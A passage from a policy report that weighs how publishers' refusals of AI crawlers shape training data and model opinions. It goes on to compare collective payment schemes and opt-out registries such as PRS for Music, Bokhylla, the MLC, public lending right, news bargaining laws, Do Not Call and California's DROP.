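The model without the refused pages did do worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and was more easily misled by deliberately altered claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model to resist false claims. If that is right, refusals by reputable newspapers could make models easier to mislead even where they do not make them more partisan. But the tests are noisy. The filtered model scored five points higher than the other on one of the ten general tests, which is not good evidence that refusals make models more capable.

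Excluding refused pages caused the clearest loss in medicine. The researchers took a model that had been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without any refused pages and continued training it on 100 billion more, with or without refused medical pages. The medical pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science. Adding refused news pages produced no consistent gain.

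These experiments probably understate how much refusals affect what a model learns about politics. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about a tenth of FineWeb, and its filter for educational text removes many partisan and misleading pages before training. Neither model was trained on sites that had barred Common Crawl from the beginning. Both models also have only 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and Fan and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently.

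They also did not measure the models' values. Their closest test was a set of questions about everyday social situations, on which the two models scored 40.4% and 41.5%. It measures whether a model can tell what people are likely to feel or do, not what the model itself approves of.

Apertus shows that a developer can honour refusals on a much larger scale. Its bigger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that its results on multilingual tests are close to the best among fully open models. But the team did not train a second Apertus that included the refused pages, so if the model has unusual opinions, nobody can tell whether the refusals caused them.

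### How training data relates to expressed values

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the connection between data and values, but did not look at refusals. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents from the separate training datasets of three families of open models and used language models to classify each document's political position. In the pretraining data, the large body of text that a model learns from first, between 4.5% and 6.2% of documents leaned clearly left or right. There were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

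The researchers then asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites, for instance on whether childcare should be free. They used 72 versions of each statement, because models often change their answer when the wording changes, and sampled 30 answers to each version. They compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, one of the model families, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any training in how to behave as an assistant.

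These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets agree with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. The result fits the idea that models get their political opinions from their training data, but it cannot show what would happen if 8% of that data were removed. Ceron and colleagues say their findings do not establish cause.

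According to Li and colleagues' summary of an experiment that Waight and colleagues published in 2026, further training on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. So a change in training text can change the views a model expresses. But the amount of such text matters, and further training on one government's media is a much stronger intervention than a rise in controlled outlets' share of English pages from 0.14% to 0.18%.

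Refusals may also affect the norms a model expresses by changing the word associations it learns. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined which words occur together unusually often on partisan sites in FineWeb. "Immigrant" tends to appear in the same sentence as "illegal" on strongly right-leaning sites and "detention" on strongly left-leaning ones. If balanced sites leave the training data, both patterns make up a larger share of what remains, and usage between the two makes up a smaller share. The researchers did not train a model to test whether it learns these associations.

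Political opinions are also only a small part of the norms a model could learn. Ceron and colleagues tested models only in English, using statements on matters such as migration and taxation. Those statements would not reveal a change in the norms a model expresses about politeness or about what adult children owe their parents, which may matter most to speakers of a small language.

### Other influences on a model's values

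Developers' own filters remove far more text than the 8% lost to refusals. For 20 widely used languages, the Apertus team kept only the third of web pages that its software rated highest, and in a later stage only the top tenth. In nine languages, it also discarded the 5% of documents that looked most toxic. Filters can also have a social skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which common filters disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The Dutch project described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) goes further than filtering and replaces most of the open web with curated sources, which its makers hope will reduce harmful bias.

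Filtering may nevertheless have little effect on a model's overall politics. Ceron and colleagues compared datasets that had been selected in quite different ways, and all of them favoured the same side on all eight issues, differing only in how strongly, for example on economic policy. If such heavy filtering leaves the general direction unchanged, the refusals to date are unlikely to reverse it. Refusals could still have a larger effect than their volume alone would imply, because they are concentrated in news, whereas most filters do not take into account whether a page is news.

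The mix of languages is also mainly the developer's choice. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English. If a dataset with that mix lost 8% of its English text and 4% of the rest, the non-English share would rise by only one percentage point. A developer who decides to train mostly on English lowers that share by tens of points.

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and preferred answers. This stage, called post-training, uses much less text, but the text can be more slanted. In OLMo 3's example conversations, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining data. On five of the eight issues, the positions in these examples were significantly stronger than in the pretraining datasets. Li and colleagues also mention earlier research in which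 a small amount of ideologically biased material at this stage shifted a model's positions, even on topics the material did not cover. Apertus's developers use a separate procedure for controversial topics. Post-training can therefore offset or exaggerate the effect of refusals on the pretraining data.

Developers who honour every refusal can still pass some of the refused content on to a new model if they train it on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Those older models may have learned from newspapers before the newspapers refused. Apertus used some synthetic instruction data in its last stage of pretraining. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic text, so it is unknown how its effect on a model's values compares with that of refusals.

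No published study appears to have measured how refusals affect a model's norms. Fan and colleagues removed the refused pages but tested knowledge rather than norms, while Ceron and colleagues tested opinions without removing anything. A team could combine the two approaches fairly easily by training two models on general web text, one with the refused pages and one without, giving both the same post-training, and asking both the same questions about policy and everyday conduct in several languages. Several runs of each would show how much the answers vary by chance. The Apertus team has published its data pipeline and training code, so the main obstacle is the cost of training models large enough to give consistent answers.

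## Which collective payment schemes have reached small rights holders?

Music societies and the UK's public lending right pay tens of thousands of people who could hardly negotiate a licence on their own, though many receive less than £100 a year. Laws that make technology companies pay for news have sent most of the money to larger publishers. None of these schemes was set up for AI training, but all of them have to pay many people whose individual shares are too small to justify separate contracts. Four questions help to compare them:

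- Does the scheme cover people who never joined?
- How much must each person do to be paid?
- How does the scheme divide the money?
- What happens to money whose owner nobody finds?

### Blanket licences for music

A café that plays the radio all day uses thousands of songs a year and cannot ask every songwriter for permission. It can instead buy a blanket licence, which covers a collecting society's whole repertoire for one fee. Songwriters and publishers give the society the right to license public performances of their music, and agreements with foreign societies add the songs of those societies' members. The fee usually depends on the venue's size or the broadcaster's revenue, not on which songs they play.

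The society then has to work out whose songs people heard. Streaming services and large broadcasters can report nearly everything they play, but cafés can't, so the society relies on samples, listening devices in selected venues, or radio playlists as a substitute. It deducts its costs from the money it collects, divides the rest in proportion to the recorded use, and splits each song's share between the writers and publisher.

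Sampling is cheap but hard on songwriters whose music few places play. Suppose only one café in 1,000 plays a song, and the society samples 50 cafés. The song has a 95% chance of earning nothing and a 5% chance of earning twenty times its share. This is fair on average, but the songwriter could wait many years for a payment.

PRS for Music, the British society for songwriters, composers and publishers, distributed £1.07 billion for 7.8 million works in 2025, according to RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties* (2026). The average was £137 per work, but a few hits could have earned most of the money while millions of songs earned very little. The 4,541 writers paid for the first time are a better guide to what small rights holders receive. They shared £1.96 million, or about £430 each, less than 0.2% of the total.

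More than 37,600 PRS for Music members earned royalties from live performances, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry*. Live performance royalties suit little-known writers because musicians who perform their own songs can send the society a set list rather than rely on being included in a statistical sample.

Songwriters who do not belong to a collecting society normally receive nothing from a blanket licence. Under EU rules, if a society cannot find the person it owes money to after searching for three years, its members can decide how to use that money.

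Competition authorities supervise these societies because each one sells the music of people who would otherwise compete. A café that finds the price too high cannot easily go elsewhere. In the United States, the two largest societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated since 1941 under settlements with the Department of Justice. The societies must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. Members can still license their own songs directly. In 1979, the US Supreme Court held that a blanket licence is not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single songwriter could offer one.

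This supervision mainly protects the businesses that pay. A minor songwriter who thinks the society's sampling is unfair gets less help from it and depends more on the society's own voting and complaints procedures.

### Norway's online bookshelf

A library that wants to put old books online cannot use an ordinary blanket licence, because many of the authors are dead or never joined the organisation that grants it. Under extended collective licensing, an organisation that represents many rights holders of a certain kind negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to those of the same kind whom the organisation does not represent.

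Bergstrøm, of the National Library of Norway, traces these licences to broadcasting in the 1960s, after which they spread to photocopying in schools and then to copying in other institutions. The aim was to legalise and pay for existing mass copying that nobody could practically license work by work. Guibault and Schroff (2018), in *Extended Collective Licensing for the Use of Out-of-Commerce Works in Europe*, argue that such a licence is legitimate only if the organisation is truly representative. Rights holders outside the organisation have not agreed to anything, so their main assurance is that people in a similar position negotiated the terms.

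Norway's National Library has digitised its entire book collection and shows much of it on a website called Bokhylla ("bookshelf"). The current terms are in Kopinor's *Bokhylla-avtalen (fra 2024)* (2026). Kopinor, an umbrella organisation, negotiated them for 23 Norwegian associations of authors, publishers, translators, photographers and others, and for foreign organisations. The agreement covers books published in Norway up to 2005. People with a Norwegian IP address can read them on screen but not download them.

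The licence automatically covers books by authors outside these associations. If one of these authors demands payment for a permitted use, the library refers the claim to Kopinor, which must pay it if it is valid. This certainty is a large part of what the library pays for.

Authors or publishers who object can ask Kopinor to remove a title. By January 2014, they had withdrawn 3,500 books, according to an AFP report in Dawn. That was equal to about 2.6% of the 135,000 works the library had online, or 1.4% of the 250,000 it planned to have. No later count appears to be public.

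Most of the withdrawn titles were school and children's books, which are profitable for publishers. Owners with income to lose evidently found out about the scheme and acted. The low number of withdrawals is weaker evidence that everyone else approved, since the heirs of a forgotten novelist may not know that the website exists. When the agreement grew to include books from 2001 to 2005, earlier withdrawals stayed in force, but owners had to send Kopinor a separate notice to withdraw the newer books.

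In the scheme's early years, the library paid Kopinor the same rate for every page, which was 0.36 kroner in 2013. Kopinor's head said a bestseller was "on an equal footing with a regional almanac from the 1930s". A 300-page novel would have brought in 108 kroner, or about €12, before Kopinor divided the money. The library now pays a fixed annual sum, which was 24.5 million kroner (about €2 million) in 2024 and rises with inflation.

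Kopinor pays authors and publishers individually where it has enough data about them and gives the rest of the money to its member organisations to distribute. The head of the library told AFP that she would rather pay copyright holders than spend money looking for them, but someone still has to find them before paying them. This is the scheme's weak point for authors outside the member organisations, and the agreement does not specify how much should reach them.

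Norwegian law also allows extended licences for archives and museums, according to Kopinor's *Extended collective licence*. The radio archive from the constructed examples might benefit from such a law because it cannot trace all its musicians. But it would first need an organisation that represents enough of those musicians, and such an organisation may not exist for a small language. The Bokhylla agreement does not license AI training, though Kopinor has a separate agreement for newspapers.

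### The Mechanical Licensing Collective

American law gives streaming services a licence to every song, even if its owner has never joined a collective scheme. The licence covers the "mechanical" right, which is the right to copy a composition rather than a particular recording of it. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit created under a 2018 law, has collected and paid out the royalties since 2021.

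Before that, the services had to find the owners themselves, and often failed. Billboard's *The MLC Receives Over $424M in Unmatched 'Black Box' Streaming Royalties* reports that they transferred $424,384,787 of unmatched royalties to the collective in February 2021. The total fell to about $397 million after officials set the final royalty rates for those years.

Five years later, the MLC had paid out nearly $236 million of this money, or just over 59%, according to its *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). About $161 million remained, part of it for songs the MLC had identified. In an earlier update, the MLC said it had matched $317 million to registered songs but paid only $229 million, because it pays only members who have claimed their shares.

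To be paid, a songwriter has to join, register each song and claim a share of it. A publisher can do this, but a songwriter without one may not realise it is necessary, because a distributor may handle only the recording. Members who know about the list of unmatched recordings can also search it and suggest which song each recording contains.

The results for newer royalties are much better. The MLC has matched nearly 92% of the more than $4 billion it has processed since 2021. At its most recent annual count, it still held about $328.2 million in unmatched royalties. It says more than 95% of the unmatched recordings have earned less than $1 each, and on average only 5 or 6 cents.

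Most of the missing owners have therefore lost very little. But even 500 million recordings at 6 cents each would account for only $30 million, so most of the $328 million must come from the small minority of recordings that earned more than $1. Some owners of those recordings could be owed a worthwhile sum.

In April 2027, the collective will begin distributing the unclaimed money to owners it has identified. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* explains that each song that earned royalties in a given month will receive a proportional share of that month's unclaimed money, starting with January 2021. The older $161 million will follow. If identified owners earned $93 million in one month and $7 million remained unclaimed, each owner would receive an extra 7.5%. A publisher that had earned $10 million would get about $750,000 more, and a songwriter who had earned $40 would get $3 more.

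The law requires some distribution of this kind, and the collective can reasonably argue that it should not hold unclaimed money forever. The rule also treats large and small identified owners equally in percentage terms. But it moves money from rights holders who did not register to those who did, and large publishers are much better at registering.

Songwriters' groups have also complained of conflicts of interest on the collective's board, according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur*. Publishers sit on the board, and those with large catalogues gain when other owners are not found. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years before distributing unmatched royalties, rather than the legal minimum of three, and the collective plans to wait six years for the 2021 royalties. In its 2026 review, the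 Office kept the collective in place and called the licence "a great success" for publishers, songwriters and streaming services, according to Music Business Worldwide.

### Public lending right

British authors receive money from the government each time someone borrows their books from a public library. Parliament created this public lending right in 1979 after a thirty-year campaign by writers. It is separate from copyright, so a novelist whose publisher controls the copyright can still claim. The publisher gets no share. The author can decline the money but cannot use the right to stop libraries from lending the book.

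According to the British Library's *Public Lending Right (PLR)*, authors have to prove their identity and register each edition that has its own ISBN, but only once. They must register by 30 June to be paid for that year's loans, and they cannot claim for earlier years. Agents and publishers cannot apply for them, so a novelist has to know about the scheme and apply personally, unlike a songwriter with a publisher, who can leave the paperwork to someone else.

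Illustrators and translators also qualify. An illustrator can claim a share even if the publisher paid a one-off fee, whereas translators paid a flat fee had no claim in the *Bartz* settlement. The illustrator in the constructed examples would still receive nothing for her online portfolio, because the scheme covers only books.

The rate for 2024/25 was 12.40 pence per loan. The smallest payment was £1 and the largest £6,600. If library users borrowed the novelist's ten books 3,000 times in total, she would earn £372. An author reaches the maximum at about 53,200 loans and earns nothing from further ones.

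The cap on payments moves money towards less-borrowed authors because the fund is fixed. If a £10,000 fund covered 100,000 loans, with 90,000 for one famous author and 100 for each of a hundred others, the rate without a cap would be 10 pence per loan. The famous author would receive £9,000 and the others £10 each. A cap of £6,600 would leave £3,400 for the others, or £34 each. The real effect is smaller because few authors account for such a large share of loans.

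| Payment for 2024/25 | Number of recipients | Share of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| £1 to £99.99 | 19,039 | 76.2% |
| £100 to £499.99 | 3,399 | 13.6% |
| £500 to £999.99 | 973 | 3.9% |
| £1,000 to £2,499.99 | 877 | 3.5% |
| £2,500 to £4,999.99 | 393 | 1.6% |
| £5,000 to £6,600 | 311 | 1.2% |

Even with the cap, the 311 people in the highest band received between 24% and 31% of the money. Public lending right therefore pays many small authors, but most of them receive little. The average payment was about £262.

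Many library loans earn no payment. DCMS's *Consultation on the Public Lending Right rate per loan*, from the British culture department, reports a £6.54 million fund and about 168 million loans. At 12.40 pence per loan, the fund covers about 53 million of them. The rest presumably include loans above the cap, loans of books by authors who live outside the eligible countries, and loans of unregistered books. The published figures do not separate these groups, so they do not show how many eligible authors miss out.

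If a registered author's bank details are out of date, the British Library holds the payment for six years and then returns it to the shared fund. It currently holds over £100,000 in such payments, a small amount compared with annual payments of more than £6 million. Since July 2025, the library has used loan data from all UK public libraries instead of estimating loans from a sample, which should help authors whose readers live mostly in one area.

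### The Google Books settlement

An ambitious attempt to pay authors for digital copying failed in court. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the rights holders, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued the next year. In 2008, the parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell online access to millions of out-of-print books unless the rights holders objected. Google would have paid rights holders 63% of the revenue and at least $60 for each book it had already scanned.

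A new registry would have collected the money and looked for the owners. Under the 2009 revision, it could have spent up to a quarter of the unclaimed revenue on this search after five years, and the rest would have gone to literacy charities after ten. These terms were more generous to missing owners than the American music rule because the people running the registry would not have received the owners' money.

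In March 2011, Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised Google Books settlement as not "fair, adequate, and reasonable". The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would also have let Google sell complete books. Chin thought Congress, not private companies, should decide what happens to books whose copyright owners nobody can find. He also objected that copyright owners would lose rights by staying silent, and that Google would gain an advantage over competitors who had not copied books without permission.

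The people who negotiated the settlement did not clearly represent everyone it would have bound. Academic authors told the court that they cared more about readers than revenue, and many would have preferred free access. Foreign authors also objected, and about 6,800 people or companies opted out. Judge Chin suggested that an opt-in settlement would remove many of these problems, but the parties never agreed on one. In 2013, he ruled that scanning books and showing extracts was fair use by Google, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Authors received no payment from the lawsuit.

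Norway's scheme also covers rights holders who have not come forward, but its parliament wrote the rule and authors' own associations negotiated the terms. The Google settlement would have covered them through a private lawsuit instead. The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement avoided this difficulty because it covered only past copying, but for the same reason it gave authors no continuing income.

### News payment laws in Australia and Canada

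Australia's 2021 news bargaining code allowed the government to force Google and Meta into arbitration if they did not negotiate with news businesses, but the government never had to do so. By August 2023, the two companies had made deals with more than 30 news businesses, according to the Australian Treasury's *Review of the News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2023). Capital Brief reported that the deals were worth A$200–250 million a year at their peak.

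The share that went to small publishers is unknown because the contracts are secret. The New Daily's *Diversity hit between the eyes* predicted that News Corp, Nine and Seven West Media would get almost 90% of the money. If that was right, everyone else shared a little over A$20–25 million a year. But The New Daily is a competing news outlet, and it made the prediction in February 2021, before the code took effect.

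The design of Australia's news bargaining code favoured large publishers. Google and Meta could choose whom to pay, and a publisher needed annual revenue of A$150,000 to take part. The Parliament of Australia's *News Media Bargaining Code* records concerns about small and new publishers, and one call to halve that threshold. The journalists' union complained that nobody could tell how much money had reached "newsrooms rather than boardrooms".

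In August 2026, Australia added a levy on large platforms' local advertising revenue. *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (Gray, 2026) gives the rate as 2.5%, while IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* gives 2.75%. Platforms can reduce the levy by making deals with publishers, and whatever they still owe goes into a fund for news businesses.

According to UTS (2026), a tenth of the fund will be split equally between the news agency Australian Associated Press and grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. Other publishers will share the rest according to how many editorial workers they have. Each worker counts as 1.2 workers at publishers with revenue under A$50 million and at those that serve regional or diverse communities. A small newsroom with five workers would therefore count as having six, so a large city newspaper with 500 would get 83 times as much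 money instead of 100 times.

Publishers must apply each year, prove how many staff they employ and maintain that number. Those that fail to report can be fined A$43,680, which might deter a publisher with three employees. The fund has no results yet, and it could be almost empty if the platforms make deals instead. UTS expects larger publishers to benefit in either case.

Google pays C$100 million a year for an exemption from Canada's Online News Act of 2023. A non-profit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, divides the money. According to J-Source's *First batch of Google's $100 million is paid*, it keeps C$2 million for its own costs and gives C$7 million to the public broadcaster CBC, C$30 million to other broadcasters and C$61 million to all other recipients.

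*How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (Reuters Institute, 2025) reports that more than 400 organisations have received payments from Google, ranging from millions of dollars for large companies to hundreds for community weeklies and college radio stations. The institute, which counts Google among its funders, also interviewed people at four small or midsize outlets. The Logic, a business news site with 26 staff, received C$170,000. The Tyee, an online magazine with about 25 staff, received C$128,000.

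By 23 April 2025, 108 businesses had received C$22.2 million in the first payments, according to Barchart. At least seven of them had received more than C$1 million each, which together made up more than 31% of the total. The other businesses, about a hundred, shared at most C$15.2 million. Many of these were not tiny either, since they received six-figure sums.

Most of the Canadian money is allocated according to newsroom size. Supporters can defend this as paying for reporting, the law's purpose, but it preserves the advantage of large newsrooms. The Logic's chief executive, who lobbied for the law, worries that they will keep growing while small ones struggle. The scheme also excludes some of the smallest outlets. The Rover, a Montreal site that relies on freelancers, did not qualify because it lacked two full-time employees. To apply for the following year, its two owners had to set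 up a company and employ themselves at the minimum wage.

IndigiNews, an independent Indigenous outlet, missed out because the application rules directed its share to a former parent company. Its publisher estimates the loss at about C$55,000, slightly more than a month's operating costs. Meta also responded to the law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so IndigiNews now spends C$16,000–20,000 a year on advertisements so that people on those services can see its stories.

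### Which features help small rights holders?

The table compares the schemes by the four questions. It includes the Google settlement as proposed, although it never took effect.

| Scheme | Covers people who never joined? | What each person must do | How it divides the money | Money without a known owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music blanket licences | No | Join and register songs | Reported or sampled use | In the EU, members decide after three years |
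| Norwegian online books | Yes | Nothing to be included, but Kopinor needs details to pay individuals | Individually where data allow | Goes to member organisations |
| Mechanical Licensing Collective | Yes | Join, register and claim songs | Reported use | Goes to owners already paid |
| UK public lending right | No | Register each edition once | Loans, up to £6,600 a person | Uncollected payments return to the fund |
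| Google Books settlement | Yes | Claim each book | Share of revenue, plus a minimum for scanned books | Pays for a search, then goes to charities |
| Australian code, 2021 | No | Negotiate a deal | As agreed with the platform | Does not arise |
| Australian fund, 2026 | No | Apply every year and report staff | Editorial workers, with extra weight for smaller publishers | Applicants share the whole fund |
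| Canadian news fund | No | Apply every year | Mostly newsroom size | Applicants share the whole fund |

Automatic coverage helps users of works more reliably than it helps owners. American streaming services can legally use every song, but two fifths of the older unmatched royalties still have not reached anyone. A scheme that covers everyone therefore also needs a budget and an incentive to find the owners. Giving unclaimed money to the members who run the scheme weakens that incentive.

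Payments reach more small rights holders when the payer cannot choose whom to pay. Google and Meta made deals with just over 30 news businesses in Australia, while the Canadian collective has paid more than 400 organisations. Canada's larger population and different eligibility rules are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Making claims easy to prove also seems to help. Public lending right requires an ISBN and a name on the title page, so authors do not have to reconstruct who owns the copyright. This model works less well for pictures and recordings, which often have no equivalent of an ISBN. A cap on large payments helps too, but it cannot make up for a small fund. The British government can also impose a cap more easily than a voluntary society can, because the society's most popular members might leave.

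The evidence is thin. The British Library publishes the number of public lending right payments in each size band, and the Canadian Journalism Collective has disclosed how much individual publications received, but these figures omit authors who never registered and outlets that were not paid. Norway's withdrawal figure is almost thirteen years old, and the accounts of who lost out in Canada come from a handful of interviews in the fund's first year. The schemes also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a cap, a simpler form or a better search for owners.

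## Which schemes let people refuse once, or as a group?

Americans can register once, for free, to refuse sales calls from every company that obeys the law, and Californians can now do something similar with companies that trade in personal data. Both schemes depend on a legal duty to check for refusals. Browser signals failed when companies had no such duty. Communities that want to refuse as a group, such as Māori speakers, rely mainly on contracts and on controlling access to their recordings.

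### One registration for all telemarketers

Before 2003, Americans who wanted to stop sales calls generally had to ask each company separately, although many states had their own do-not-call lists. According to GAO's *Telemarketing* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) saw growing evidence that these separate requests were ineffective and too much work for consumers. Site owners who have to name every AI crawler in robots.txt have much the same problem.

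The National Do Not Call Registry replaced most of this work with a single step. People register their number online or by calling from the phone they want to register. Companies that make sales calls must check the registry and remove newly registered numbers from their own call lists at least every 31 days. Registrations do not expire.

The callers pay for the system. Access to five area codes is free, and since October 2026 each additional one has cost $85, or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo's *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* (2026)). The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation (National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026)). Anyone who receives more than one illegal call from the same company within a year can also sue for up to $500 per violation without proving a loss, and a court can triple the amount if the company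 broke the rules deliberately (US Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (1999)).

Americans registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) counts 258.5 million active registrations in September 2025, though one person can register several numbers.

The registry probably did reduce calls from legitimate companies, but nobody measured by how much. In an early survey cited by the FTC, registered people reported 6 sales calls a month and unregistered people reported 22. Registered people said their calls had fallen by 80% on average. The GAO found the 80% figure questionable because respondents had to remember how many calls they had received at least three months earlier. The FTC had no count of calls from before the registry to check it against.

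The registry has much less effect on callers who ignore the law. Internet telephony lets them call cheaply from anywhere and display a false number. Complaints to the FTC about illegal robocalls, which play a recorded message, rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in 2017. They fell to 92,000 in 2024, then rose to 133,000 in 2025. Complaints are an imperfect measure because many people never report a call.

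Since 2003, the Federal Trade Commission has filed 173 lawsuits over billions of unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million, or at most about 20 cents a call. Regulators have therefore also acted against the companies that carry the calls. In 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) removed more than 1,300 telephone providers from a database they must be listed in to connect to the US network. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

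Charities, pollsters and political campaigns may still call registered numbers, and a company may call its customers for 18 months after their last purchase unless they ask it to stop. The FTC describes "consent farms", websites that offer free prizes or job leads and trick visitors into agreeing to calls from dozens or hundreds of companies. The FTC does not accept this as consent and has sued the operators.

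### Who signed up, and who got the calls instead

Registering for the Do-Not-Call list was free and took a few minutes, but sign-up rates still varied between groups. *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, matched registered numbers to county data. Sign-up rates were higher in counties with higher incomes and more education, and lower in those with more people of Latino origin or more households isolated by language. These county averages do not show which individuals registered, and richer people may have had more reason to sign up because they received more sales calls. But the language result suggests that a simple form is not enough if people never hear about it in a language they understand.

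People who did not register may have received more calls because others did. HKUST (2017) summarises a study by Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png, who compared markets before and after enforcement began in October 2003. Later registrations were 3.1% higher where the first wave was 1% larger. The researchers think telemarketers turned to the remaining people, who on average were more willing to buy, and that the extra calls led some of them to register too. They inferred this from registrations and did not count calls.

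Refusing AI training would not shift the burden to others in quite the same way. A telemarketer who cannot call one household has time to call another, but a crawler that skips the illustrator's portfolio would probably have copied other sites anyway. Refusals make the remaining works a larger share of the training data, but developers do not usually copy those works more often as a result.

### Browser signals with and without a law

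The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from 2002, required websites to describe their privacy practices in code. A browser could compare this description with its user's preferences and block cookies, the small files that advertisers use to recognise a browser. The system depended on honest descriptions, and nobody systematically checked them. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of the roughly 33,000 short P3P policies they examined. Google wrote in its policy, in English, that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted the company's cookies anyway.

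With Do Not Track, the browser added "DNT: 1" to each page request, asking the site not to track the user. American law did not require sites to comply, and most ignored the request. The standards group working on it closed in 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. In 2023, when few companies still paid attention to the signal, a Berlin court ruled that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored Do Not Track, because such a signal can be a valid objection under EU data protection law.

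Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests to signal that the user doesn't want the site to sell or share their personal data. The main difference is that some US states legally require businesses to respect the signal. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists four that did as of November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey.

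California has enforced this duty. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. In 2025, the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in a case brought by the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, partly for the same reason. A few penalties of this size may persuade other large companies to comply, but they don't show how many have.

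Compliance is also difficult to measure from outside. Researchers often read a short code in which a site records whether the user has opted out. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) warns that this code reflects the site's behavior imperfectly, and that some sites covered by the law do not use it. Sites' statements about data sales also seem unreliable. *PrivAudit* (2026) examined 1,000 popular websites and found that 43.6% of those that claimed not to sell data still set other companies' advertising cookies on the first visit. The test did not depend on the Global Privacy Control signal, so this figure is not a failure rate for the signal, and a cookie alone does not prove an illegal sale.

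The states also had to decide whether a default counts as a person's choice. Colorado's rules accept a signal that is on by default if the person chose a browser marketed as protecting privacy, but not if the browser came pre-installed on a device. Under a similar rule for AI training, Shoptet's default would probably not count, because shopkeepers choose Shoptet to sell goods. California will instead require browser makers to offer the setting from January 2027, so users won't need to install an extension.

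### California's single deletion request

Data brokers sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Californians already had the right to make these companies delete their data, but had to know which ones held it. About 150 of some 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026).

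The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents on 1 January 2026, sends one request to every registered broker. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the form takes less than ten minutes to fill in and the request reaches more than 600 companies. The platform converts each detail, such as an email address, into a code called a hash. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and look for matching codes, so they do not receive the original details of people who are not in their records. But a broker that knows someone only by an old email address will not find them unless they entered that address.

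Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They then have 45 days to delete the matching data, so a request can take about 90 days. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* adds that brokers must keep a list of people who have asked for deletion, so they do not collect or resell the same data later. Information the government makes public is exempt. The penalty is $200 a day for each request a broker fails to fulfil.

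MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports that more than 500,000 people had signed up by 25 August to have brokers delete their data. Reaching 600 brokers individually would have taken them 300 million requests. But they are only a little over 1% of Californians, whereas the Do Not Call Registry received about 18 numbers for every 100 Americans in its first three months. One reason may be that sales calls interrupt people, while most people never notice data brokers. CalPrivacy has been setting up stalls at farmers' markets and food fairs to tell residents about their rights.

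These figures count the people who asked for deletion, not the amount of data brokers deleted. According to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's briefing, CalPrivacy plans to review what brokers did in the first 90 days, which ended in late October. Independent audits of each broker will begin in 2028. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026), enforcement has so far focused partly on brokers that failed to register, because a deletion request cannot reach an unregistered company.

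### Why copyright does not protect a language

Unlike a phone number or an email address, which belongs to one person or household, a language belongs to everyone who speaks it, and copyright law doesn't recognize that kind of owner. Suppose an elder told a traditional story on the radio in 1985. The broadcaster usually owns the rights in the recording, and the elder may have rights in the wording. But the story itself may be centuries old, with no known author, and nobody owns the vocabulary or pronunciation, which are largely what a speech recognition model learns.

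Copyright also expires, so the oldest recordings lose protection first. These are often the most valuable to a community because they preserve the speech of people who learned the language before it declined. SfTI's *Māori Data Futures Hui*, the record of a 2019 meeting in New Zealand, says that some Māori data is "older than Europe and North America" and objects to fitting it into a much more recent European economic model.

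### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

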